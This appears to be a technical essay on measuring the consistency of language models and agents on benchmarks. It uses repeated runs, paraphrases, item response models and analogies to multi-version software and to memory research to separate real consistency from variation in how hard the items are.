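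If the variants of an item differ in difficulty, the spread can also lower the score, as in the earlier example where edits made some items harder and others easier. A more general identity for pairs covers both cases:

excess = covariance of the two chances across items + average covariance within items

The first term measures whether items that are easy in one version tend to be easy in the other. The second measures whether success on one version of an item makes success on the other more likely. Only the second term is evidence of a link between versions, but the group score gives only the sum of the two.

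### Repeated runs on τ-bench

Repeated runs are the simplest case because the task is identical each time, so no variant can be harder than another. In *τ-bench*, a language model plays a customer who wants to change an order or a flight booking. The agent passes if the database ends up in the correct state and the customer has received the required information. *τ-bench* sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the simulated customer, so much of the variation between runs comes from the customer's wording.

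To estimate the chance of k successes in a row, the developers run each task n times and count the successes, c. They calculate the share of possible selections of k runs that contain only successes, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k), and average it over the tasks.

The original *τ-bench* leaderboard, now of historical interest, lists these scores for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the table, "equal" is the score if every task were equally hard, and "beta" is the score from a fitted model of how task difficulty varies.

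| Successes in a row | Airline | Equal | Beta | Retail | Equal | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 46.0% | fitted | 69.2% | 69.2% | fitted |
| 2 | 32.6% | 21.2% | fitted | 57.6% | 47.9% | fitted |
| 3 | 26.3% | 9.7% | 26.1% | 50.9% | 33.1% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 22.5% | 4.5% | 22.1% | 46.2% | 22.9% | 46.5% |

On airline tasks, four successes in a row are five times as common as they would be if all tasks were equally difficult. Two in a row are more common by 11.4 percentage points. If differences in difficulty are the only cause, the agent's chance of success varies across tasks with a standard deviation of about 34 points. An agent with a 12% chance on half of the tasks and an 80% chance on the other half would have this spread.

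The beta distribution is a standard way to describe how a quantity between 0 and 1 varies. It has two parameters, a and b, and can be flat, peaked in the middle or high at both ends. If the tasks' chances of success follow it, the expected score for k successes in a row is:

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

The first two airline scores give the parameters a = 0.54 and b = 0.63. Both are below 1, so the distribution is high at the ends, with many tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails. The formula predicts 26.1% for three successes and 22.1% for four, and the observed scores were 26.3% and 22.5%. The retail predictions are equally close.

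This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the first two scores tightly limit the others. However difficulty varies across tasks, the expected airline score must be between 23.1% and 29.3% for three successes, and between 16.4% and 28.4% for four. The lower limits apply if some tasks always fail and the rest are equally hard, and the upper limits if some tasks always succeed and the rest are equally hard. Even the lower limit for four successes is far above 4.5%, so the excess doesn't depend on choosing the beta distribution.

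The beta distribution fits GPT-4o less closely. The agent's airline scores are 42.0%, 27.3%, 22.0% and 20.0%, but the distribution predicts 20.5% and 16.5% for the last two. The actual scores are consistent with four runs on each of the 50 tasks, so we can work out how many tasks the agent passed zero, one, two, three or four times.

| Runs passed out of four | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
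| GPT-4o, tasks | 14 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Expected with equal difficulty | 5.7 | 16.4 | 17.8 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| Expected with the beta fit | 15.2 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.3 |

The gap between 20.0% and 16.5% is less than two tasks, which could easily be chance. The assumption that all tasks are equally difficult fits the results much worse, because it predicts fewer than two tasks with four passes and the agent had ten.

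On *τ-bench*'s retail tasks, GPT-4o passed 61.2% of single attempts but had less than a 25% chance of passing eight in a row, and the paper called such agents "quite inconsistent". The baseline, which assumes that all tasks are equally difficult, is about 2%. The paper puts the score close to 25%, which is low compared with accuracy but very high compared with the baseline. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) also treats the score for k successes in a row as a measure of consistency and robustness. The score estimates how likely an agent is to succeed on all k attempts, but it does not separate the agent's repeatability from the mix of easy and hard tasks.

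The developers ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and found a wide range of success rates, which is direct evidence that the tasks differ in difficulty. Tasks that required more database changes were harder, so some of the spread is predictable from the tasks themselves.

Some of the airline spread may come from faulty tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out 24 of the 50 tasks for problems such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions and past dates that make the request impossible. An agent that handles such a task properly may fail it on every run, which raises the excess. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet must have passed some of these 24 tasks on some runs. If it had failed all of them every time, it would have needed 88% accuracy on the other 26 to reach 46% overall, and its score for two successes would have been at least 40.7% instead of 32.6%.

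### Conditions that runs share

Shared conditions, like difficulty spread, can raise a group score above the baseline. If evaluators make all the runs of a task in one session, every run may be affected by the same conditions, such as an overloaded server, a broken tool, or a cached reply. The runs would then tend to succeed or fail together even if all tasks were equally hard.

Suppose all the airline tasks are equally hard, but each task's session has its own chance of success, drawn from the beta distribution fitted above. The expected scores for one, two, three and four successes are then exactly the same as before. We therefore can't use the leaderboard to tell differences in task difficulty from differences between sessions. Knowing how often each task succeeded doesn't help either if all the runs of a task come from one session.

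Running every task in a second session would show whether the excess comes from the tasks or the sessions. The evaluator would pair one run of each task from the first session with one from the second, and calculate the share of pairs in which both succeed. If the excess comes entirely from the tasks, this share should be 32.6%, the same as for two runs in one session. If it comes entirely from the sessions, the share should fall to 21.2%, the square of the accuracy. A share of 30.3% would mean that about four fifths of the excess comes from the tasks and one fifth from the sessions.

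The order of the results within a session can also help show whether conditions changed partway through. If the runs are independent, a task's successes should be scattered at random, so long streaks would suggest a change. A condition that lasted for the whole session would not cause such streaks.

If the tasks cause the excess, the tasks that an agent passed four times today are probably safe to give it tomorrow, but if the sessions cause it, those tasks may not be safe. *Bank-World* states that its scores are probabilities for new attempts only if attempts are independent, given the task and a fixed setup. Milletarì and Kundu make the same independence assumption and leave dependent runs to future work.

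### Twenty runs of 507 tasks

More recent agents show similar patterns in much larger samples. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Every run starts with a fresh copy of the data, which removes one kind of shared condition because changes made in one run can't affect the next. The table shows how often five of the models passed each task.

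| Model | Accuracy | Tasks never passed | Sometimes passed | Always passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 67 | 358 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

If all tasks were equally hard, we would expect even Claude Opus 5 to pass only 0.15 of the 507 tasks on all 20 runs. All five models score so far above this baseline that we learn almost nothing about them from the fact that they exceed it. The differences between the models are more informative. GPT-6 Astra is less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol but passed nearly three times as many tasks on all 20 runs.

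Phi between two runs of the same task is about 0.85 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol, calculated from the confidence intervals that Li and colleagues published for accuracy. Those intervals come from resampling whole tasks, so their width reflects how much success rates vary between tasks. The phi values exclude the part of that variation that is noise from having only 20 runs.

Faulty tasks can't explain most of GPT-6 Astra's repeated failures. Kimi K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so at least 116 of the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never passed were possible. Milletarì and Kundu point out that difficulty depends on both the agent and the task, and compare it to a school assignment that challenges some students more than others.

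Repeated runs can only partly separate difficulty spread from consistency. Across the same 507 tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the same outcome in all 20 runs on 378 tasks, compared with 149 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so GPT-6 Astra was more predictable. But many of its repeated outcomes were failures. And because every run of a task uses the same opening request, we can't tell from the counts whether GPT-6 Astra would still pass a task if the customer phrased that request differently.

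Princeton's results for the 26 remaining airline tasks show the same pattern. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency also rewards repeated failure. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 32.1%, has the second-highest consistency score of the 13 agents, 0.69.

Shared conditions may also have affected the 20-run results. Li and colleagues count system errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failures of the agent. An outage during the runs of one task could make that task look harder than it is, and the published counts do not list these errors separately.

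Some of the spread in difficulty is between business areas. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.6% of attempts on retail tasks but only 8.3% on car insurance tasks. If all the tasks within each of the five areas were equally hard for this model, the differences between areas would still put the two-run score about four points above the baseline. The total excess is about 16 points, so most of the spread is within the areas.

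A beta distribution with the right average and variance fits GPT-6 Astra's results well but GPT-5.6 Sol's poorly. For GPT-6 Astra, it predicts about 232 tasks that the model always passes and about 150 that it never passes. The observed numbers are 231 and 147. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicts 138 and 49, but the observed numbers are 82 and 67. The gap arises because GPT-5.6 Sol passed at least 70 tasks between 17 and 19 times out of 20, while the beta distribution predicts that it would pass more of its strongest tasks every time.

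The poor fit is evidence against that particular shape of difficulty spread, but not against independent runs, since another shape could fit the counts. Likewise, the close fit for GPT-6 Astra doesn't prove that its runs were independent.

The inequality at the start of this section can also distort the estimate of a group score. Li and colleagues estimate the chance of 20 successes in a row by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts then contributes 0.36, although the agent failed it once. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method overestimates the group score on average, because random errors in the success rates have the same effect as extra variation in task difficulty. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the method gives 22.0%, while the share of tasks with 20 successes is 16.2%. Comparing the 22.0% figure with the baseline would overstate the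 excess.

*Bank-World* provides a smaller example. If all tasks were equally difficult, the score for four successes in a row would be the square of the score for two. The model listed as Opus scored 32.7% for two, which predicts 10.7% for four, but it scored 27.2%. The model listed as Gemini scored 24.4% for two, which predicts 6.0% for four, but it scored 12.9%. That is about twice the prediction, although, as noted earlier, there was no task it passed on every run.

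### Effects that cancel

A spread in difficulty can also hide a shortcut. For example, the model from the previous section, which knows the answers to 40 of 100 label-changing pairs and has 70% accuracy, might give the same answer to both items in 24 of the other pairs and guess each answer at random in the remaining 36.

The model gets both answers right in all 40 known pairs, in none of the 24 pairs where its answer doesn't change, and in a quarter of the 36 guessed pairs, which is nine on average. Its expected group score is therefore 49%, exactly the baseline for 70% accuracy. The other expected outcomes also match independence, with exactly one answer right in 42% of pairs and both wrong in 9%. Phi is zero, and a larger test would not help because there is no deviation from independence to detect.

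The two effects cancel in the identity for pairs. The model has a 100% chance of answering each version of the known items correctly, and a 50% chance on each version of the others if its unchanging answer is equally likely to be yes or no. The covariance of these chances across items adds six points. On the 24 items with an unchanging answer, the model always gets one version right and the other wrong, which subtracts six points.

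The next table keeps the 40 known items and varies how the model answers the other 60.

| Unchanging answer | Random guess | Accuracy | Group score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 items | 60 items | 70% | 55% | +6 |
| 12 items | 48 items | 70% | 52% | +3 |
| 24 items | 36 items | 70% | 49% | 0 |
| 60 items | 0 items | 70% | 40% | −9 |

In the second row, the model ignores the edit on 12% of the items and still scores above the baseline. So a score above the baseline on a label-changing test doesn't rule out a shortcut, and a score at the baseline doesn't show that the errors are independent.

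Pairing each item with a paraphrase would reveal the mixture in the third row. An unchanging answer would then be right on both versions half the time, so the expected group score would be 40 + 12 + 9 = 61%, 12 points above the baseline. In this case, each of the two effects adds six points.

### Coincident failures in software

Engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and take a majority vote. If the versions failed independently, a majority would almost never fail on the same input.

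Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development does not guarantee independent failures. They defined the intensity of an input as the share of all possible programs that would fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail is the average of the squared intensity, so it exceeds the product of their separate failure rates by the variance of the intensity. They proved that failures are independent only if the intensity is the same for practically every input.

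Two coins illustrate the result. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The probability is higher because the coins share the condition, even though they do not influence each other.

Small variations in intensity can have large effects when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. The intensity is zero for almost 99% of inputs and never more than 10%. A vote among five programs would reduce the failure rate more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent, but reduces it only about 100-fold with this varying intensity. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

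*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper in the same field, calls this model the first major breakthrough in the mathematical study of diverse programs and describes its key idea as variation in the "difficulty" of inputs. The same mathematics applies when one language model attempts many variants of an item, rather than many programs attempting one input.

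Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption with real programs. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

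Six of the programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. The difference was about 100 standard deviations. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of these failures came from shared misconceptions. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot that 180 degrees also counts. This mistake made one program fail on 231 cases and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37.

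Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and noted that the students had named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. They also listed other possible explanations, such as common mistakes being harder to find in testing. Their result ruled out independent failures on randomly chosen inputs but did not show whether failures were still linked among inputs of equal difficulty.

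The distinction hardly mattered for their purpose. They wrote that, operationally, it matters only that programs fail together, because a vote fails whatever the reason. The distinction also hardly matters to a company that needs an agent to succeed on every attempt, but it does matter to a researcher who wants to know whether a model treats two versions of a question alike.

### Simpson's paradox in memory tests

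Psychologists faced a similar difficulty when they gave people two memory tests on the same words. To find out whether the tests depend on the same memories, they counted how many words a person got right on both, on one, or on neither. In his 1980 paper *Simpson's Paradox and the Analysis of Memory Retrieval*, Douglas Hintzman warned that combining such counts can be misleading.

Simpson's paradox is the possibility that a relationship in a whole population differs from the relationship within each part of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, a medical treatment has a higher success rate than no treatment among both men (about 61% versus 57%) and women (about 44% versus 40%). When men and women are combined, the success rate is 50% with or without the treatment.

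In a memory experiment, the groups could be kinds of words. If some words are easier on both tests, this difficulty spread will make the combined counts show a positive relationship even if there is none for any single word. The combined counts can instead show a negative relationship if a property of the words helps on one test and hurts on the other. Common words, for example, are usually easier to recall than rare words but harder to recognize. The invented figures below give an example.

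| Words | Recalled | Recognized | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 common | 70 | 60 | 44 | 42 |
| 100 rare | 30 | 80 | 26 | 24 |
| All 200 | 100 | 140 | 70 | 70 |

For both common and rare words, people succeed on both tests slightly more often than independence predicts. This relationship disappears in the combined counts in the last row, because the words that are easier to recall are harder to recognize. A researcher who saw only that row would conclude that the two tests are unrelated. Other differences between words, or between the people who took the tests, could distort the figures for common and rare words in the same way.

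## Can consistency be measured with difficulty held fixed?

In the memory example, a researcher could separate common words from rare ones because word frequencies are known from outside the experiment. Benchmark items rarely come with a measure of difficulty. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, worked without one by collecting many paraphrases of each item and comparing how much a model's results varied within items with how much they varied between items.

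### Splitting the variance

Let θ be the share of an item's paraphrases that a model answers correctly. The average of θ over the items, A, is the model's accuracy. If each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer 0, the variance of all the scores is A(1 − A), and it splits into two parts:

A(1 − A) = average of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ

The average of θ(1 − θ) is the variation within items. It is zero if, for each item, the model gets every paraphrase right or every one wrong. Srikanth and colleagues attribute this variation to paraphrasing. The variance of θ is the variation between items, which they attribute to properties of the problems, such as difficulty.

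Their main measure, *paraphrastic consistency*, is the chance that a model gets two paraphrases of the same item both right or both wrong. For one item this chance is θ² + (1 − θ)², which equals 1 − 2θ(1 − θ). Over the whole test:

paraphrastic consistency = 1 − 2 × average of θ(1 − θ)

At accuracy A, this measure can't fall below 1 − 2A(1 − A), the value it takes when θ is the same for every item. A model that answers four out of five paraphrases of every item correctly has 80% accuracy and a paraphrastic consistency of 68%, the minimum at that accuracy. A model that gets every paraphrase right on 80% of the items and every paraphrase wrong on the rest has the same accuracy, but its consistency is 100%. Above 50% accuracy, the minimum rises with accuracy, which is the same problem that raw agreement has. Dividing the variance within items by A(1 − A) adjusts for this and gives the share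 of variance due to phrasing.

All of these quantities can be computed from accuracy and the pair score, because the variance of θ equals the excess. Paraphrastic consistency exceeds its floor by twice the excess, and the share of variance due to phrasing is 1 − phi.

When each item has only a few paraphrases, the formula overstates consistency because it includes the chance of drawing the same paraphrase twice. A model that tossed a coin for each of eight paraphrases would average 56% instead of 50%. Multiplying the average of θ(1 − θ) by n/(n − 1) corrects this, where n is the number of paraphrases per item.

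### Consistent models near chance

Srikanth and colleagues used 1,000 items from two kinds of reasoning test. In one, a model reads the beginning and end of a story and chooses the more plausible of two middle sentences. In the other, it decides whether a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion. For example, if a woman throws a bowling ball, the fact that it first falls in the gutter weakens the conclusion that she is getting a strike. Crowdworkers wrote the paraphrases, and one of the researchers checked whether each kept the correct answer. This left 7,782 paraphrases, about eight per item.

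The models are outdated, but their results still show how the measures behave. The next table covers the story test, with the last two columns calculated from the published accuracy and consistency.

| Model | Accuracy | Paraphrastic consistency | Floor | Share due to phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 52.4% | 100% | 50.1% | 0% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 51.4% | 79.1% | 50.0% | 42% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 77.3% | 79.7% | 64.9% | 58% |
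| RoBERTa | 81.5% | 86.3% | 69.8% | 45% |

The bag-of-words model, which classifies a text by its words and short phrases, is perfectly consistent but barely more accurate than a coin toss, probably because it gave one answer throughout. When Srikanth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 5% or less of the usual examples for the other test, it also made the same prediction every time, with high consistency and about 50% accuracy.

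RoBERTa is seven points more consistent than GPT-3 Curie, but phrasing accounts for a similar share of the variance in both models, so most of the gap comes from RoBERTa's higher accuracy. Another experiment compared five RoBERTa-style models trained on between one million and about 30 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Accuracy and consistency both rose with more training data. Beyond 100 million tokens, however, the share of the variance due to phrasing stayed roughly constant, so the later gains in consistency were about what higher accuracy brings by itself.

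The share due to phrasing also depends on which items are in the test. Srikanth and colleagues chose items to cover the full range of RoBERTa's confidence in the correct answer, so difficult items were far more common in the sample than in the original test. On the unweighted sample of the story test, RoBERTa had 56.4% accuracy and phrasing accounted for 61% of its variance. When they reweighted the items to match the original test, using the same model answers, the share fell to 45%.

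Measured consistency also depends on the choice of paraphrases. RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones in three of the four datasets, and the human paraphrases were more varied in wording and grammar.

### Two explanations for the same counts

Suppose a model gets every variant right on 60 of 100 items and every variant wrong on the other 40. One explanation is that the 60 items are easy and the 40 are hard, for this model and for most others. Another is that all 100 are about equally hard in general, but this model has learned 60 of the facts so firmly that wording makes no difference. Both explanations predict the same results for this model, however many items and variants the evaluator adds.

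For one model on interchangeable variants, agreement within items and difficulty spread are the same quantity. Accuracy A fixes the total variance at A(1 − A), so less variation within items always means more variation between them. Labeling the two parts "paraphrasing" and "difficulty" is an interpretation that the model's own results can't confirm.

Variants are interchangeable if no variant type is systematically harder than another and all of them test the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists what prompt variants should share to test the same thing: the task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Known differences between variants provide some extra information, as the split by correct answer did for answer preferences, but they don't show how hard the underlying item is.

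Results from other models can provide that information. Other models should do well on the same 60 items if those items are easy in general, but on a different selection if the tested model has just learned those facts.

### Difficulty from people and other models

An evaluator can estimate difficulty by recording how many people answer each item correctly, or test designers can grade the items by what a solution requires. GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files, grades its tasks from simple lookups to complex work with several tools. Such grades do not depend on any model's results, but the number of steps a task takes a person may not reflect how hard it is for a model.

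The share of other models that solve an item is often easier to obtain. Srikanth and colleagues used this kind of measure when they selected their items. They trained 64 simple classifiers and sorted items into easy and difficult by how often the classifiers got them right.

*Item response models*, which come from educational testing, estimate difficulty and skill together. They start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives each question one difficulty, d, and each model one skill, s:

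chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

When skill equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It is 73% when skill is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking AI models by average score comes close to assuming the Rasch model. If the total score contains all the information about an AI model's skill, and answers to different questions are independent once skill is fixed, then the chance of a correct answer must follow the Rasch formula.

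An evaluator can use the formula to build a baseline that allows for difficulty. The evaluator estimates each variant's difficulty from other models' results and the tested model's skill from its accuracy. The baseline is found by multiplying the predicted chances of a correct answer across each item's variants, then averaging these products over the items. Suppose each item is a pair of variants and the tested model has a skill of 1. Both variants have a difficulty of −1 in half of the items and 1 in the other half. The predicted chances are 88.1% and 50%, so the expected accuracy is 69.0%. The ordinary baseline is the square of this, or 47.7%. The baseline that allows for difficulty is the average of 77.6% and 25%, or 51.3%. A group score of 51% would be more than three points above the first baseline and slightly below the second.

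The two-parameter version also lets questions differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, and the three-parameter version adds a minimum chance of success from guessing. Ali checked which versions could reproduce the most basic pattern in the rotation data, the strong correlation that skill produces between questions. For single answers, the Rasch and two-parameter versions failed because they don't account for guessing. For questions that a model had to get right in all four rotations, those two passed, and the three-parameter version with a 25% guessing floor failed, because lucky guesses rarely succeed in all four. Ali rejects any null model that fails this check, because a null that doesn't reproduce the effect of skill can't be used to test for effects beyond skill.

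Faulty questions can distort the difficulty estimates. If the answer key is wrong, strong models may fail more often than weak ones, and the question will look hard because of the error. Under the Rasch model, success on any question should correlate positively with total score, so Truong and colleagues flag questions with a negative correlation as suspect. Experts who reviewed the flagged questions in nine benchmarks found flaws in up to 84% of them.

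A rough check needs only two models and no fitting. Suppose models A and B both have 70% accuracy on originals and on paraphrases, so every baseline is 49%. Model A gets both versions right in 57% of pairs, an excess of eight points. The evaluator then combines A's result on each original with B's result on its paraphrase, and both are right in 54% of cases. This five-point excess must come from the items or from something the two models have in common, since a link between A's own answers cannot produce it. The other three points of A's excess are specific to A.

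### How much a null model can absorb

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines what happens when a null model for agreement between AI models includes difficulty. Many researchers worry about "monoculture", in which separately built AI systems make the same mistakes. The usual comparison assumes that two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ will both be right or both be wrong on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of questions, and real models agree more than that.

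Jo and colleagues used results from 72 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and from 451 models on a harder set of 11,994. They fitted an item response model to each dataset, subtracted the predicted chance of a correct answer from each result, and correlated the remainders between language models. When they assumed all questions were equally difficult, the correlations were strong, as in earlier studies. When they let difficulty vary by question, the correlations shrank substantially and some became slightly negative. Much of the apparent monoculture could therefore be models succeeding on the same easy questions and failing on the same hard ones.

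In their second experiment, by contrast, the researchers trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest used two other methods. When the researchers estimated difficulty from the forests alone, the forests' errors seemed almost unrelated, although all 40 worked in the same way. If all the forests failed on a case, the item response model classified the case as hard. The correlation between forests appeared as the researchers added the other models, and then 25 artificial ones with independent errors. Similarly, OpenAI's language models looked independent when analysed alone but correlated when analysed with other companies' models.

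Difficulty estimates therefore depend on the reference models and are least informative when those models are alike. For the 72 language models, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether errors were independent or the models were too similar to reveal a link.

They also proved that for any data, there is a null model that fits. The proof assumes a separate type of question for each pattern of right and wrong answers across the models. On each type, a model's chance of success is 100% if the pattern has it answering correctly and 0% if not. Given the type, every outcome is certain, so the errors are independent. With m models, at most 2ᵐ types are needed. In practice, the remaining correlations moved gradually towards zero as Jo and colleagues let the item response model use more kinds of skill.

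The proof also applies to variants of one item. Four variants give 16 patterns of right and wrong answers, and 16 item types can reproduce any group score, above or below the baseline, with no link between variants. The question of whether errors are independent at fixed difficulty therefore has no answer until the evaluator restricts what counts as difficulty. The Rasch model imposes one such restriction by requiring each variant to have the same difficulty for every model.

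The result also depends on the choice of reference models, because they can reveal only the part of difficulty that they share with the tested model. Suppose all the models from one developer tend to misread "unless". If an evaluator tests one of them and uses only the others to estimate difficulty, items with "unless" will look hard, and the baseline will hide the shared habit. Models from other developers would expose the habit, but they may all fail an item on maritime law while a tested model trained on an unusual amount of it gets every paraphrase right. The resulting excess over the baseline looks like consistency, although the item was simply easy for that model.

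Jo and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide in advance, on theoretical grounds, which variation the null model may explain, then repeat the analysis with every reasonable null and investigate any disagreement. In their example, a null with two kinds of skill separated the 451 models into two clusters. The clusters largely matched who had built the models, rather than strengths in particular subjects. The second "skill" was therefore part of the monoculture they wanted to measure, so they left it out of the null and concluded that some monoculture was present.

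### Repeated runs of each wording

The variation within items can have two causes. A model may respond to the wording, or its answers may vary at random even when the wording stays the same. Srikanth and colleagues could ignore random variation because their models gave a fixed answer to each text. Most current models can answer the same text differently each time, so a single answer to each paraphrase is not enough to separate the two causes.

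Running each wording several times separates the effect of wording from random variation between runs. The evaluator takes the chance of two right answers to the same wording and subtracts the chance of one right answer to each of two wordings of the same question. The difference is the variance due to wording. The next table shows three invented models, each with 70% accuracy, a baseline of 49% and a total variance of 21 points.

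| Model | Same wording twice | Two wordings | Due to items | Due to wording | Due to random variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 49% | 49% | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Wording only | 70% | 49% | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Mixed | 60% | 55% | 6 | 5 | 10 |

With only one answer per paraphrase, the first two models would look identical, even though one has a 70% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the wording, and the other always succeeds on 70% of each item's wordings and always fails on the rest. For the mixed model, wording would appear to account for 15 of the 21 points, when it accounts for only five.

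Random variation also lowers phi. The mixed model's phi between wordings is 0.29, but the correlation between its underlying chances of success on two wordings is 0.55. If wording had no effect and the items differed in difficulty, that correlation would be 1, but phi would still be below 1 for any model whose answers vary from run to run.

*Brittlebench* (2026), which tests sensitivity to prompt changes, splits variance into the same three parts. It runs each item only once per prompt change, so it presents its figure for prompts as an upper limit. A few runs per wording reduce the problem but don't remove it, as *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) explains, because the observed success rates still contain noise. With five runs and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone gives the observed rate a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. An evaluator who treats these rates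 as exact will again overstate the effect of wording.

The relative size of the two effects varies with the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) measured both for creative work. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated sampling from the same model accounted for 11%. For quantity of output, prompts accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%. With only one sample per prompt, a researcher studying quantity could easily mistake sampling noise for an effect of the prompts.

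This appears compatible with *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which attributes only about 1% of the variance in reasoning results to repeats. Its repeat effect appears to cover only changes that raise or lower a system's results on a whole benchmark from one run to the next, so it can be small even when many answers change, as long as the gains and losses cancel. Random changes on individual questions would fall into the quarter of the variance that *ReasonBENCH* leaves unexplained.

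Repeated runs give an accurate estimate of the model's chance of success on each wording, but they don't show why the chances for two wordings of an item are similar. Both may be high because the item is easy or because the model treats the wordings as equivalent. Telling these explanations apart still requires information from other solvers.

### Shared seeds and shared prompts

The split into three parts assumes that separate runs are independent. Ali tested this with a prediction about single models. A model's knowledge doesn't change between passes through a test, so each question should have the same chance of success on every pass. Success on one question should therefore be uncorrelated with success on another across passes, unless something outside the model's knowledge links them.

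Ali detected no links between questions in 12 experiments of 30 to 100 passes, in which each answer had its own random seed (the number that determines a model's random choices). The test would usually have missed small clusters, since it detected simulated links among nine questions at most a quarter of the time.

Answers to different questions were linked when all the questions in a pass shared a seed. The software then draws the same random numbers for every question, and these numbers determine which of the likely answers the model gives. If they favour B on one question, they favour B on every question that the model answers at the same step. The share of answers with each letter varied between passes about 12 times as much as chance would produce. This did not show in the total number of right answers, because passes that favoured B gained on questions whose answer was B and lost on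 the others.

Shared example questions had a similar effect. Ali placed five solved examples before every question in a pass and changed the examples between passes. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the examples' answer letters, so a set with many Cs led to more C answers throughout the pass. Qwen2.5-7B did not copy the letters, but its results still agreed more between passes that shared an example.

Ali's links were between different questions, but the same mechanism could connect variants of one item. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer yes or no to each variant. With separate seeds, it gets both right 25% of the time. If the variants share a seed and the model answers at the same step in each, it gives both the same answer. Its group score is then 50% on paraphrases and zero on pairs with opposite correct answers. The first score would suggest a very consistent model and the second a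 model that ignores the edit, even though each answer is random. Ali's remedy is to give every sampled answer its own seed.

### A consistency score for agents

Rabanser and colleagues calculate their outcome consistency score from repeated runs. If p is the share of runs in which an agent passes a task, the score is the average over tasks of:

(2p − 1)²

The score ranges from 0 to 1. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the score is paraphrastic consistency on a different scale, with repeated runs in place of paraphrases. Doubling paraphrastic consistency and subtracting 1 gives the score.

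This score has a floor that depends on accuracy, although the paper presents its reliability measures as independent of accuracy. At accuracy A, the lowest possible average score is (2A − 1)², which occurs when every task has the same chance of success. This floor is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0 at 50%. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, and so does an agent with a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. The first agent's score equals its floor, so it has no excess. The second agent has 50% accuracy and therefore a floor of 0, so its excess and its phi are both 0.64.

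The paper's appendix describes the score as normalized by the maximum variance at a given accuracy level. The formula instead divides by 0.25, the maximum variance at any accuracy. To adjust for accuracy, an evaluator can subtract the floor and divide by the distance from the floor to 1:

(score − (2A − 1)²) / (1 − (2A − 1)²)

The result is phi between two runs of the same task.

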